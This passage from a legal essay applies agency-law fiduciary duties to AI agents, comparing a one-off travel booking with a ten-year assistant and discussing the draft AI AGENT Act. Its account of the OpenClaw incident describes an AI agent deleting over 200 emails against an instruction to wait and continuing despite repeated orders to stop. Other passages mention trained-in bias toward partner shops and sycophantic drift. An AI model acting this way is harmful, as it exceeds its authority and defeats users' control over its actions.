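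The third Restatement includes neither the distinction between special and general agents nor the inherent power. According to one of its comments, the labels "special" and "general" matter less than the circumstances that lead people to use them. Two of the 1928 advisers had similar views. One considered the difference important only as evidence of the agent's position, and the other doubted that it marked any real division.

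The third Restatement can do without the distinction because it defines apparent authority more broadly. Under its definition, a principal who puts someone in a position signals to outsiders that the person has the powers that usually go with it. The grocer can therefore be liable for the sugar without a special rule for general agents. DeMott also criticises the inherent power because it came with no reason for holding the principal liable. In 2000 an Indiana court used it to hold a company to a deal that its president had made without authority, although the other side knew that similar deals had previously needed the board's approval.

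This history is a reason not to treat the two roles as separate legal categories. The third Restatement has no separate rules for continuous service, though continuity is still evidence of what an agent may do and what outsiders may assume.

### Loyalty and care

Under section 8.01, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit "in all matters connected with the agency relationship". This duty makes the agent a fiduciary. Many fiduciaries have wide discretion over another person's interests, but DeMott stresses that an agent owes loyalty even with no discretion and no access to the principal's property.

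More specific duties follow from it. An agent must not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business (section 8.02), deal with the principal on behalf of the other side (8.03) or compete with the principal (8.04). Unless Ana has consented, the travel agent breaches his duty by taking 20 euros from a hotel for sending her there, even if the room was the best in Lisbon and she paid nothing extra. He also may not book her into a flat that he secretly owns.

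An agent hired for one booking must be as loyal as one appointed for ten years, but the duty covers fewer matters and less time. In a ruling that DeMott cites, a court distinguished two kinds of stockbroker. A broker who only carries out a client's orders owes fiduciary duties from when the client places an order until the broker executes it. The duties of a broker who manages the account at his own discretion aren't confined to single orders. If the shares fall the next morning, the first broker has no continuing duty as an agent to respond, but the second may have to act. Ana's travel agent is like the first broker, and her assistant is like the second.

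Ana can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. Section 8.06 requires the agent to act in good faith, deal fairly with her and disclose the facts that would affect her decision. Her consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. For the travel agent, a short conversation about one commission is enough. The assistant can't rely on a clause from his first week letting him profit from her affairs as he sees fit. He might get valid consent to take commissions on her insurance renewals, but buying her holiday home himself in year seven would need a separate conversation.

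When an agent has been disloyal, a court may order him to forfeit his pay for the period of disloyalty. The court may then have to decide whether a long appointment is one relationship or a series of tasks. In *Phansalkar v. Anderson Weinroth & Co.*, an employee of a small investment bank worked on four deals in his last eighteen months there, and in three of them he took investment opportunities for himself without the bank's consent. Because the bank hadn't paid him deal by deal, the court based the forfeiture on the period of his disloyalty. By the same reasoning, a dishonest assistant on a monthly salary could lose pay for honest work done in the same months, while an assistant Ana paid by the task might keep the fees for the honest tasks.

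Under the standard of care in Section 8.08, an agent must act with the "care, competence, and diligence normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances". An agent who claims special skills must perform as someone with those skills would. The travel agent should check the dates, the location and the cancellation terms. If the assistant presents himself as a trained bookkeeper, Ana can expect him to keep her accounts as well as a trained bookkeeper would.

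Because the rule refers to "similar circumstances", it requires different things of the two agents. A careful person who runs someone's finances for ten years would compare insurance policies from time to time without being asked, while a careful travel agent wouldn't look at the client's policies at all. The parties can also change the standard of care by agreement more easily than they can change the duty of loyalty. For example, Ana might accept a lower standard from a nephew who helps her with paperwork for free.

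Under section 8.12, an agent who handles the principal's money must also keep it separate from anyone else's and account for what comes in and goes out. The travel agent can account for it with a receipt. The assistant needs records good enough for Ana to see where 40,000 euros went in a year. The duty to account applies to both single errands and long appointments, although it takes far more work in the latter.

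### Instructions and the deleted emails

Section 8.09 requires an agent to act only within his actual authority and to comply with the principal's lawful instructions. The travel agent may not book a room at 160 euros, and if Ana calls to ask for twin beds, he must look for them. She can give her assistant new instructions in year eight even if those instructions breach the contract the two of them signed in year one. When the assistant applies an old instruction, he should follow what he reasonably understands her to want now, which may differ from what she wanted when she gave it.

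A human agent who did what the AI agent did in the OpenClaw incident of February 2026 would have breached both duties. Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose emails it deleted, had used it for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, where it performed well. According to TechBriefly (2026), she then connected it to her main inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". She reported that it deleted more than 200 emails and that she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on. The agent "attempted" to delete emails and she repeatedly told it to stop, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

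The likely cause was context compaction. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so in long sessions the software compresses earlier text to make room. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, compaction probably began because the main inbox was so large. Yue said that during compaction the agent lost her instruction to wait.

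A human assistant in the same position would have had authority to read the emails and draw up a list, but not to delete anything. His weeks of good work on the test inbox would be evidence of competence, but Yue had never said that such work would earn him the right to delete. Forgetting her instructions wouldn't give him that right either, because a reasonable agent keeps track of the principal's instructions. Losing track of one might also breach his duty of care.

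Before the incident, Yue had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, though she thought she might have missed something. A stray instruction of that kind would make little difference to a human assistant, who couldn't reasonably read a general request for initiative as cancelling a specific request to wait.

### Information and confidentiality

Section 8.11 requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass information on to the principal. DeMott says this duty covers facts material to the agent's work, including facts about his own conduct. If the assistant forgets to pay a bill, he has to tell Ana. In her chapter on the scope of agency, DeMott also includes facts that the agent has reason to know the principal would want.

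Ana's assistant handles her money, so the unclaimed refund in her inbox is material to his work and he must tell her about it. The refund has nothing to do with a hotel in Lisbon, but if the travel agent sees it while looking for her booking confirmation, he has good reason to think she would want to know. Under the wider description, he should probably mention it too. The two agents differ more in what they should look for, since a diligent assistant goes through the post for things like refunds and the travel agent has no reason to.

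Passing information on is especially important in a long appointment because the law generally treats a principal as knowing the material facts that her agent learns in his work. If the landlord writes to end Ana's lease and the assistant puts the letter in a drawer, the notice period may start even though she has never seen the letter. But DeMott notes that an agent who has hidden something from his principal can't use this rule to argue in his own defense that she knew it.

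Under Section 8.05, an agent may not use or disclose the principal's confidential information for his own purposes or anyone else's, and this duty continues after the agency ends. The travel agent knows when Ana's home will be empty, and he must keep her dates to himself even after he has booked the room. The same duty covers much more information for the assistant, who has read ten years of medical letters and bank statements.

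The rule is less useful when information moves between parts of Ana's own life. If the assistant tells her employer about the cardiologist's letter while arranging her sick leave, he is arguably acting for her purposes, so section 8.05 may not apply. Whether he should have told the employer depends on what Ana would have wanted and how much a careful assistant would have revealed. Such decisions come up often in a long appointment, and the confidentiality rule leaves most of them to the agent's judgement.

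### Powers of attorney, trusts and guardianship

All the duties so far assume that Ana can still give instructions. DeMott distinguishes agents, who act as extensions of the principal, from fiduciaries who act as substitutes for the person they serve. Someone appointed for years may start as an extension and become more like a substitute.

Under a power of attorney, Ana can give instructions while she has mental capacity. If she loses that capacity permanently, an ordinary agent's authority ends, but under section 3.08 a written document can keep the authority in force. The agent then has the same powers as before, but Ana can no longer tell him how to use them.

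Section 114 of the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, a model law that states can adopt, sets out an agent's duties. Colorado's *C.R.S. Section 15-14-714 Agent's duties* uses the same wording with small changes. An agent must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. He must also act in good faith and within the authority she granted. The document appointing him can't remove these three duties. Whitton (2013), who was the act's Reporter, also puts known expectations before best interest.

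This order helps when Ana's brother asks for a loan while she is in hospital. If she has told her assistant that she will always lend her brother money in an emergency, the assistant should probably make the loan, provided he has authority to lend, even if keeping the money would be better for her. If the assistant has no idea what she would expect, he has to consider her interests. Her two earlier loans make this harder because he must decide whether they show what she expects now or only what she once did. Working out the wishes of someone who can no longer express them raises further difficulties.

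On Gabriel's list of alignment targets, the standard here moves from instructions and intentions towards interests. This happens when the agent doesn't know what the principal expects, whatever the length of the appointment. A power of attorney may cover only the sale of one house, and the same order of standards would apply to that sale. In a long appointment, though, the agent more often doesn't know what the principal expects, and finding out is harder once she has lost capacity.

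The principal has less control over trustees and guardians. A trustee holds property for somebody else's benefit under the terms of a trust, and the beneficiaries usually can't tell the trustee how to invest it. A court appoints a guardian to make decisions for a person who can't make them, and that person can't simply dismiss the guardian.

The duty of loyalty doesn't become stricter under a power of attorney, even though the principal has less control. In Colorado, the agent must act loyally, avoid conflicts of interest and take care unless the power of attorney provides otherwise. An ordinary agent needs specific, informed consent before he can depart from loyalty. The more flexible rule for powers of attorney may suit families, since a daughter who manages her mother's money may also stand to inherit it.

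The law mostly strengthens protections that don't depend on the principal paying attention. An overview of the uniform act in the Maine Legislature's records lists several such safeguards. The principal must meet stricter requirements to grant powers that could use up her property or change who inherits it. The act also specifies who may ask a court to review the agent's conduct. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), agents must keep reasonable records even if the power of attorney says otherwise. The Maine Legislature's *§5-914. Agent's duties* replaces the best-interest fallback with the standards of care that apply to trustees. Trustees normally owe accounts to their beneficiaries, and guardians normally report to the court that appointed them.

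If Ana becomes unable to check her assistant's work, others can check it for her, as long as he has kept records and they have the right to see them. This is the closest the law comes to a duty that grows with the length of the appointment. But it depends on her losing control, which could happen in the second month or not at all in ten years.

### Where the duties come from

Agents owe fiduciary duties because of their status as agents, so once a court finds that an agency exists, Ana doesn't have to prove that she trusted the agent or depended on him. The parties also can't escape the duties by declaring in their contract that nobody is a fiduciary, if the arrangement is otherwise an agency.

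In other relationships, a court looks at the facts to decide whether one person placed enough trust in another to create fiduciary duties. A neighbour who has advised Ana on her savings for years but can't sign anything for her isn't her agent, though a court might still hold that he owed her loyalty. DeMott compares the two approaches to the difference between a light switch and a dimmer. In her example, *Martin v. Heinold Commodities*, an Illinois court required a commodities broker to explain its complicated fees to customers before they became clients, because they had no other way to understand the fees. Long dependence could create or deepen duties in the same way, so the facts of a relationship may matter more for a standing representative than for a courier.

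Legal scholars disagree about the nature of these duties. In *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993), Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that they are ordinary contract terms. In their account, nobody can write down everything an agent should do, so courts fill the gaps with the terms both sides would have chosen if bargaining had taken no time or money. DeMott holds that people choose to enter an agency relationship but the law then imposes the duties. She adds that American law treats a breach of them as a tort, a civil wrong like negligence or fraud.

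The contract view fits people's freedom to set the terms of an agency. In *Reale v. Sotheby's*, a coin collector who had consigned his collection to an auction house claimed he had told it not to involve a particular expert he detested. The auction house consulted the expert anyway. The court found no breach because the contract gave the auction house complete discretion over which experts to consult, which placed that decision outside its duties as an agent.

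The same view has more trouble with the rules on consent and bribes. People can normally waive a contractual right without learning every material fact, but a principal can't waive an agent's duty of loyalty that way. An agent who takes a bribe must also hand it over to the principal, even if the principal lost nothing. Easterbrook and Fischel's supporters could reply that most principals would choose these strict terms because they can't watch their agents. That is plausible, but if every strict rule counts as something the parties would have wanted, it's hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

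Larry Ribstein, who also favoured a contractual approach, linked the duty of loyalty to handing someone broad power over one's property. As DeMott recounts, he thought that a principal's control over an agent might be inconsistent with handing over such power. On his view, Ana's assistant might be a fiduciary while her travel agent owed her only what their contract required. DeMott replies that someone who owes no fiduciary duties isn't an agent at all. Current American law supports her view, which also makes sense of the hotel booking, since a travel agent with little discretion can still take a secret commission.

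The dispute matters more for the assistant, because a ten-year contract has more gaps. Under Easterbrook and Fischel's theory, a court filling a gap might have to work out what terms Ana would have agreed to in year one for a problem that arose in year eight. On DeMott's view, the court would start from the duties that every agent owes, which require different things of the two people in Ana's example.

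| Duty | Travel agent who books one hotel | Assistant for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty (sections 8.01 to 8.04) | Take no commission from the hotel without Ana's informed consent | Take no such benefit in any of her affairs, and get consent for each act or specified type of act |
| Care (8.08) | Check the dates, location and cancellation terms | Meet the standard of a careful person in each part of the job, and look for what needs doing |
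| Authority and instructions (8.09) | Stay under 150 euros and follow any change she makes before the booking | Follow new instructions, and read old ones in the light of what she wants now |
| Information (8.11) | Report on the booking, and probably mention anything else she would clearly want to know | Report important letters, changes in her finances and his own mistakes |
| Confidentiality (8.05) | Keep her travel dates and card details private, even afterwards | Keep her medical, financial and personal information private, even afterwards |
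| Accounts (8.12) | Give her a receipt | Keep her money separate and maintain records that show where it went |
| Acting when her wishes are unknown | Ask her | Ask her if possible; under a power of attorney, follow her known reasonable expectations and otherwise her best interest |

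## Who owes these duties when the agent is software run by a company?

If a program replaces Ana's travel agent, nobody has agreed to act for her. Under the Restatement, an agency relationship requires the agent's consent, which software can't give. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that American law treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Ana also couldn't enforce a duty of loyalty against the program. She can't sue it, because it has no legal personality, and it owns nothing it could use to repay her.

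The company behind the program can consent, own assets and appear in court. But Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would treat the company as Ana's agent, because a principal must have direct control over what an agent does. Ana can tell the program to look for twin beds, but she can't tell the company how to train its model or which hotels to sign deals with. Her position resembles that of the Priceline customers, who named a price but had no say in how the company found the room. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore use agency law as a template for the duties and look to Congress or regulators to impose them. A court might still treat the company as the user's agent if the user can redirect the program at every step.

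Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* finds that AI agents raise familiar problems of human agency, including agents having information their principals lack and having divided loyalties. Applying the duty of loyalty to AI agents is harder. According to Goodman's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), Kolt concludes that loyalty would need specific mechanisms in both the design of AI agents and the rules that govern them. For example, a court can make a disloyal human assistant forfeit his pay, but a program has no pay to lose, so a penalty is only useful if it falls on somebody who can change the program.

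One company may train the model, another may run the service, and a third may supply the booking tool. Genasci Smith and colleagues would place these duties on both the developer of the model and the company that offers the agent to users. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), the philosopher Benjamin Lange assigns duties according to what each company controls. A company that sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, while a company that controls monitoring owes care in monitoring. If Ana's agent favours certain shops because of its training, the company that set the training objectives may have been disloyal. The company that controls monitoring may have been careless if it had the purchase records and never checked them.

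### A duty limited to the task

Genasci Smith and colleagues would make a company a fiduciary only while an agent under its control acts with a user's delegated authority, and only within the scope of that delegation. They take this limit from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on private pension plans, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. For example, a company that chooses a pension plan's investments and prints its leaflets is a fiduciary only when choosing the investments.

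In the hotel case, the provider would have to tell Ana about any commission that could influence the booking. It couldn't steer her towards its partners in ways that materially undermined her interests. It would also need her informed consent to use her data for anything except carrying out her instructions, and that restriction would continue after the booking. It would have to ask her before the agent took certain high-stakes actions. The brief gives an example very close to Ana's case, in which an agent reserves an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones that have better reviews.

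The brief also recommends technical limits on an agent's authority. At present, an agent typically logs in with the user's credentials, so a bank or hotel can't distinguish it from the user or refuse requests that exceed its authority. Genasci Smith and colleagues prefer short-lived credentials that cover one task and can be revoked by the user in real time. A credential for the Lisbon booking could identify Ana and the company running the agent, allow the agent to spend up to 150 euros a night on certain dates, and expire once the agent had booked the room.

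This arrangement suits a task delegate. The ten-year agent's scope, "correspondence, money and medical appointments", is so broad that confining the duty to it hardly narrows the duty. Short-lived credentials would still help, because a thief who stole the credential for one electricity bill couldn't empty Ana's account. But if Ana has to approve each credential, she takes back much of the work she wanted to hand over. If the agent can obtain them automatically, they protect her less from the agent than from thieves. They also don't prevent omissions, since an agent that never compares insurance policies never needs a credential to do so.

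Genasci Smith and colleagues would begin with sectors that already have fiduciary duties, such as healthcare and finance. At first, the law could therefore cover the ten-year agent's work on Ana's bank account and medical appointments but not the hotel booking, even though a duty with clear limits fits the booking best.

### Duties that arise from reliance

Lange derives duties from the relationship between the user and the company, which he calls the developer. He gives three conditions:

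1. The company has continuing discretion over interests central to the user's welfare.
2. The user can't adequately protect herself against the company's choices.
3. The user comes to rely on the company over an extended period of use.

The interests he means include mental health, decision-making capacity, time and attention. Ana's ten-year agent also handles her money and medical appointments, so her case easily meets the first condition. As for the second, she can change the settings, withhold information or leave, but she can't inspect the training data or the company's tests. The third becomes true as she shares more with the agent and arranges her life around it.

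Discretion over someone's interests isn't enough to create a fiduciary relationship, since employers have it over their employees without being their fiduciaries. For Lange, the deciding factor is an undertaking, in which one party expressly or implicitly commits to acting in the other's interest and the other reasonably relies on this. A provider gives such an undertaking by designing an assistant that seems attentive, constant and concerned for the user, which invites her to rely on the provider's continuing judgement. Lange argues that fiduciary law typically recognises such undertakings even when a contract, such as the terms of service, disclaims them.

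A provider could argue that a friendly tone is only a style, and that nobody thinks a cheerful shop assistant has promised to put customers first, but this is less convincing from a company that markets its agent as "an extension of you" and asks for access to the user's inbox. A provider might also try to escape the duties by giving its agent a cold manner. Lange's account partly answers this, because the strength of an undertaking also depends on what the system is for, and an agent built to run someone's finances invites reliance even if it writes drily.

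The strength of the undertaking also depends on how much disclosure and personalisation the system invites, and on how continuous and long-lasting its use is meant to be. Once the undertaking is strong enough, the provider owes all four duties Lange distinguishes: loyalty, care, candour and good faith. Candour and good faith largely concern what a company tells users about changes to the system and its reasons for making them. Each duty becomes more demanding as users rely more on the system and more of their interests come under the company's discretion. The provider of a companion chatbot, for instance, owes the same duties as the provider of a productivity assistant, but must show more care and candour.

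This supports the view that standing representatives have the same duties as task delegates, but heavier. But Lange's threshold also means that the providers of some task delegates owe no fiduciary duties at all. If Ana uses a booking tool only once, its provider probably hasn't invited enough reliance. A human travel agent would owe her loyalty for that one booking, and Genasci Smith and colleagues would extend a similar duty to the provider. Their approach is better on this point, because a provider can take a secret commission on a single booking.

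The gap may be small in practice. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant meets all three factors if someone has used it for months, given it custom instructions and entrusted it with personal context. If Ana asks such an assistant to book a hotel in Lisbon, its provider already owes her fiduciary duties when the search begins. The provider's duties could therefore differ between two identical bookings, depending on its history with the user.

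### Conflicts that cost the user nothing

Lange's duty of loyalty requires a provider to eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict, so that its own interest doesn't shape its decisions. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. Suppose the provider of Ana's agent earns commissions from some hotels. It could eliminate the conflict by refusing commissions and charging Ana a fee instead. It could try to neutralise the conflict by keeping commission data away from the people and software that rank rooms, and having an outside reviewer test the rankings. If the agent still favoured the hotels that paid, the provider would have to stop offering hotel bookings.

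A conflict of interest is harder to neutralise when it results from a model's training. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, at least in principle, so a firm can change one without the other. But if a company trains a model to keep users coming back, the company's interest becomes part of how the model responds. Lange argues that current methods cannot easily separate that interest from the model's responses.

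Training an agent on signals that track benefit to users creates no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute for those signals. For example, Ana might give full marks to an agent that cancels her cardiology appointment without comment. Relying on ratings is therefore at first a question of the provider's duty of care. If the provider knows that the ratings mislead and leaves the problem alone because a fix would reduce engagement, it is also disloyal. Targets for retention or revenue create the conflict directly.

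Lange's most contestable claim is that a conflict of interest breaches loyalty even if nobody is worse off. In his example, a trustee invests trust money in a venture she personally profits from. She has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiaries were entitled to a decision made without that conflict.

Two agents would each book Ana the same room, the best available in Lisbon, for 140 euros, but the hotel pays one agent's provider 20 euros for the booking. Ana gets the same result either way, so it isn't obvious what she could complain about.

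One practical argument is that providers could keep nearly all their secret commissions if Ana had to prove a loss, because small biases are very hard to detect. That is a good reason to ban secret commissions, but it doesn't show that this commission wronged her.

A better argument depends on what the agent would have done if a hotel that pays no commission had offered a better room. If it would still have chosen the hotel that pays, Ana got the right room by luck, and she has a real complaint because she had asked for a choice that depended on what suited her. A litigant has a similar complaint when a judge takes a bribe from the other side, even if the judge would have ruled the same way without it. If the agent would have switched to the better room, Ana's complaint is weaker, since the provider's interest had no effect on the choice.

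So Lange's claim is convincing for conflicts that could have changed the decision, and it is a sensible precaution when nobody can tell whether they could have. It would be implausible if applied to every commercial interest. A company that charges a monthly fee wants Ana to renew, and that alone doesn't wrong her. Lange accepts this, writing that loyalty requires only that the company not put its commercial interests above the user's interests. His two statements are consistent if the breach is making decisions under a conflict that the company should have eliminated or neutralised.

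Under American agency law, as in Lange's account, an agent can breach its duty without causing the client a loss, but the law gives more weight to the client's informed consent. Lange gives disclosure a smaller role because he thinks the conflicts of interest are built into how companies develop assistants. Genasci Smith and colleagues also consider disclosure insufficient, because users need time and skill to evaluate it and may never see the options an agent rejected.

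### Harms that only the provider can see

The tilt in Ana's shopping could arise without a conflict of interest. A provider that gains nothing from the tilt and hasn't noticed it may have met its duty of loyalty, but Lange's duty of care still applies. A company breaches that duty if it could detect a pattern of harm but doesn't look for it, whatever it would have done with the information.

He is mainly concerned with psychological harms. An assistant that agrees with everything may, over weeks, reinforce a vulnerable person's delusions or an isolated person's dependence on it. Each reply can seem harmless to the person reading it, but the drift is visible in data from many conversations.

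The same reasoning applies to money. Ana would need six months of receipts to detect the tilt, but a provider with 10,000 customers who shop as much as she does handles that many purchases roughly every 26 minutes. The provider still needs a fair price to compare each purchase with, but it gathers evidence so much faster than Ana that there is a strong reason to place the duty on the company rather than rely on users to be vigilant.

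Fiduciary law usually limits the duty to investigate to reasonable inquiry, and a company has an incentive to call monitoring unreasonably expensive. Lange would let reviewers with no commercial ties to the company examine its training data, monitoring systems and cost estimates, then publish what they find. He would also require written procedures for responding to problems that monitoring reveals.

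Monitoring also gives the company more power over the people it watches. To detect a harmful pattern in how Ana's agent handles her medical appointments, the provider may need information about her health. A provider might instead encrypt her data so that its staff can't read it. Lange accepts this design if the company chose it to protect privacy, but not if the company chose it to avoid learning about harms. Outsiders would find these motives hard to tell apart, and he relies on documented reasons to make them reviewable. He leaves open how to balance care against privacy in general. That question is more pressing for the ten-year agent, because its provider has the most reason to monitor it and holds the most private material.

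### The duties in the AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed putting some of these duties into federal law. He released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It isn't law, and was still pending in committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it.

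The provisions discussed below come from the June draft from Senator Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). Individual duties may differ in the introduced bill, though it is also 25 pages long and cites nearly all the same statutes. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the bill's duties closely matches the draft, but parts of that account may describe the June text, because its closing note still refers to the bill's introduction as a future event.

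The draft bill covers agents that deal with online platforms that have more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. Users would have the right to appoint an agent to act for them on such a platform, and the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. In Goodman's example, an Amazon customer could bring her own shopping agent. If she used Amazon's Alexa instead, Amazon would have to ensure that it served her interests. Much of what Ana's ten-year agent does, such as writing to her landlord, would probably fall outside the bill.

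The draft sets out six duties. An agent must:

- protect the privacy and security of the user's data;
- avoid acting in ways that benefit the agent to the user's detriment, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or conflict with her directions or reasonable expectations;
- use her data only as reasonably necessary for the services she has delegated, and never for advertising, profiling or sale;
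- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position;
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to her on request;
- pass its authority to another company's agent only with her express, specific and revocable permission, in which case the second agent has the same duties.

No contract, terms of service or consent from the user can waive these duties.

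The draft defines the agent as software, so it formally imposes all six duties on a program. The provider must take reasonable measures to make the program comply, and a "pattern or practice" of violations counts against the provider. A 2% tilt across 800 purchases looks like a pattern. It is less clear whether anyone is responsible if an agent makes one disastrous purchase despite reasonable precautions. Genasci Smith and colleagues avoid this problem by imposing the duty directly on companies.

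Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent's actions legally bind the user, or who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. In the firm's example, a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than she expected. Agency law has rules for a human agent in this position, but the bill doesn't adapt them to software.

The rule against self-dealing is weaker than Lange's duty of loyalty and the Restatement because it applies only when the agent benefits "to the detriment of the user". A secret 20-euro commission on the best room in Lisbon might be lawful, unless a court or the FTC decided that users reasonably expect an agent not to take one. Read literally, the rule concerns benefits to the software, but the commission would go to the software's provider.

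The six duties apply regardless of how long an agent has served, but some require more of a standing representative. The hotel agent can satisfy the duty to keep records with a short log. A ten-year log may be too long for Ana to read, and the draft gives only her the right to request it. The draft directs the FTC to assess compliance regularly, but unlike the laws on powers of attorney, it has no procedure for relatives to seek a review. The limit on passing authority to others also requires more in a long appointment. A general permission from year one probably isn't specific enough to let the agent have another company's agent prepare Ana's tax return in year six.

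### When following directions would cause harm

According to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), a statement from the senator's office, the bill would require agents to act in users' best interests. The draft's list of duties doesn't use that phrase. It prohibits foreseeable harm to the user and separately prohibits acting against her directions or reasonable expectations, but it has no rule for when the two conflict.

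These duties can conflict even over a hotel booking. Suppose an agent has information that Ana may have to cancel her trip. It finds a refundable room for 140 euros a night and the same room at a nonrefundable rate of 110. She tells it to book the cheaper one. If she cancels, she will lose the money, and that loss is reasonably foreseeable. If the agent books the refundable room instead, it acts against her directions.

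The stakes are higher when Ana tells her ten-year agent to cancel the cardiology appointment she has already put off twice. Suppose the clinic takes bookings through a platform large enough for the draft bill to cover. The agent has read the doctor's letters, so it can foresee harm if she doesn't go. The draft restricts how an agent accesses and manages things, so leaving the appointment in place may not count as a violation. On that reading, an agent trying to comply has a reason to refuse whenever an instruction looks risky. Ana can't remove that reason by accepting the risk, because the draft doesn't let her waive the duty.

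The ban on waivers would stop providers from putting a waiver in the terms of service, which most users would accept without reading. But the draft treats an informed adult's considered decision the same way as a clause buried in those terms. The Restatement's rule on informed consent distinguishes the two, and the Uniform Power of Attorney Act at least ranks the principal's expectations above the principal's interests. The FTC, which would write regulations under the bill, might interpret "harm" to exclude ordinary risks that a user knowingly chooses. That would settle the hotel case, but the case of a missed cardiology appointment would still be difficult.

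### Information fiduciaries and their critics

The proposals of 2026 build on an older one that Congress never adopted. The legal scholars Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain argued that online platforms should be "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of doctors and lawyers. As Goodman explains, platforms would have to keep users' data secure and act in users' best interests.

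In 2019 two other legal scholars, Lina Khan and David Pozen, published a critique. Lange summarises three of their objections: platforms have a structural conflict with their users, enforcement is difficult at such a scale, and the fiduciary label may displace stronger measures.

The structural objection is serious for any company that earns more when users buy from its partners or spend longer with its product. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that companies in healthcare and finance already owe fiduciary duties to patients and clients, and that these duties sometimes override duties to shareholders. The comparison is weaker for an agent that depends on advertising than for one that users pay for directly, because the provider's main income gives it a reason to influence the user's choices. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to strain advertising-based business models and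 push providers towards subscriptions or flat fees. If that happened, the duties would reduce the conflict that Khan and Pozen identified.

Agents also differ from the platforms in the original debate, because a social network mostly shows people things, whereas an agent's whole purpose is to act for its user. Ana has better grounds to expect loyalty from a service that books rooms in her name than from one that shows her photographs of hotels. Lange similarly limits his argument to extended relationships with AI assistants and doesn't defend fiduciary duties for platforms in general.

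Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough to enforce these duties, because users can't see most breaches and each one costs them little. A user is unlikely to sue over 2.80 euros on a hotel room. They recommend that providers report serious incidents to the FTC, and the AI AGENT Act would add requirements to register and keep records. The draft act would also require the FTC to count each affected user as a separate violation when it sets a fine, so a small overcharge across a million users could become very expensive.

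Goodman doubts that current technology can supply records that reliably explain why an agent acted as it did. She also points out that a mistaken guess about what a user wants can be hard to distinguish from favouring the provider. If Ana's agent books a partner hotel and says it thought she wanted somewhere quiet, that explanation may be impossible to check. An auditor could learn more by checking whether many bookings consistently favour partner hotels, since honest mistakes shouldn't produce that pattern. The auditor wouldn't need to know what happened inside the model in any single case.

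The FTC would still have to act on what auditors found. Goodman expects the agency to be more politicised after the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies.

Lange answers the last objection by presenting fiduciary duties as an addition to regulation and competition policy, and the AI AGENT Act combines its duties with rules that open large platforms to competing agents. Even so, legislators who have passed a duty of loyalty might feel they have dealt with the problem. The draft Act contains a smaller version of this political risk, because an agent certified by an approved body would be presumed to comply with its duties. Lange himself warns that companies might adopt superficial measures and claim to have met their obligations.

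### Agents that run on the user's own computer

Ana could avoid some of these conflicts by running an open-source agent such as OpenClaw at home, along with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. No company could then change her agent overnight or adjust it to keep her subscribed. If the program ran at home but sent each request to a company's model, that company would keep much of its control.

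A fully local agent could still have problems from its training. If the original developer's model favours certain shops, the copy on Ana's computer does too. This bias is also harder to notice, because no provider can compare her purchases with those of thousands of other users. Running the agent locally gives her more privacy and control, but it removes the provider, which Lange expects to look for hidden harms.

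It is also unclear who would owe Ana any duties. Lange leaves open whether they would fall on the original developer, the person running the model or nobody. Genasci Smith and colleagues limit their proposal to agents under a company's control, and companies generally don't control downloaded models. The AI AGENT Act draft counts a user who runs her own agent as its provider. Ana would therefore have to register with the FTC before her agent could use the bill's platform interfaces. She would also be responsible for making it comply with duties owed to herself, which she couldn't waive.

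Registration might help platforms identify agents, but a duty to oneself adds little protection. Another approach is to build duties into the software through shared technical standards. *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft note from W3C, the web's main standards body, argues that browsers and other programs that stand between people and websites should serve only their users, and that web standards should embody the duties these programs owe them. Such standards could limit what a local agent shares with a website. They would be less useful for judging whether it had neglected Ana's insurance for six years, and they wouldn't give her anyone to sue.

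## When should an agent follow the person's words, and when its own judgement?

The draft AI AGENT Act has no rule for directions that would harm the user who gives them. Political theorists have long argued about the similar question of whether elected representatives should vote as their constituents wish or as they themselves think best. Ana's agent faces a version of this question when she tells it to cancel the cardiology appointment.

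### Burke's judgement and Madison's doubts

Edmund Burke gave the best-known argument for a representative using his own judgement on 3 November 1774, just after Bristol had elected him to the British Parliament. The city's other new member had told voters that their instructions should bind him. Burke disagreed in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. He accepted that a representative should give constituents' wishes great weight and always put their interest before his own. But he argued that a representative also owes them his judgement, and betrays them if he gives it up to follow their views.

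Burke gave two reasons for members of Parliament to follow their own judgement rather than their voters' instructions. Voters who issue instructions decide before the debate, perhaps three hundred miles from the people who hear the arguments. He also thought that Parliament served the whole nation and was not "a congress of ambassadors" in which each member acts as an agent for one place against the agents of other places.

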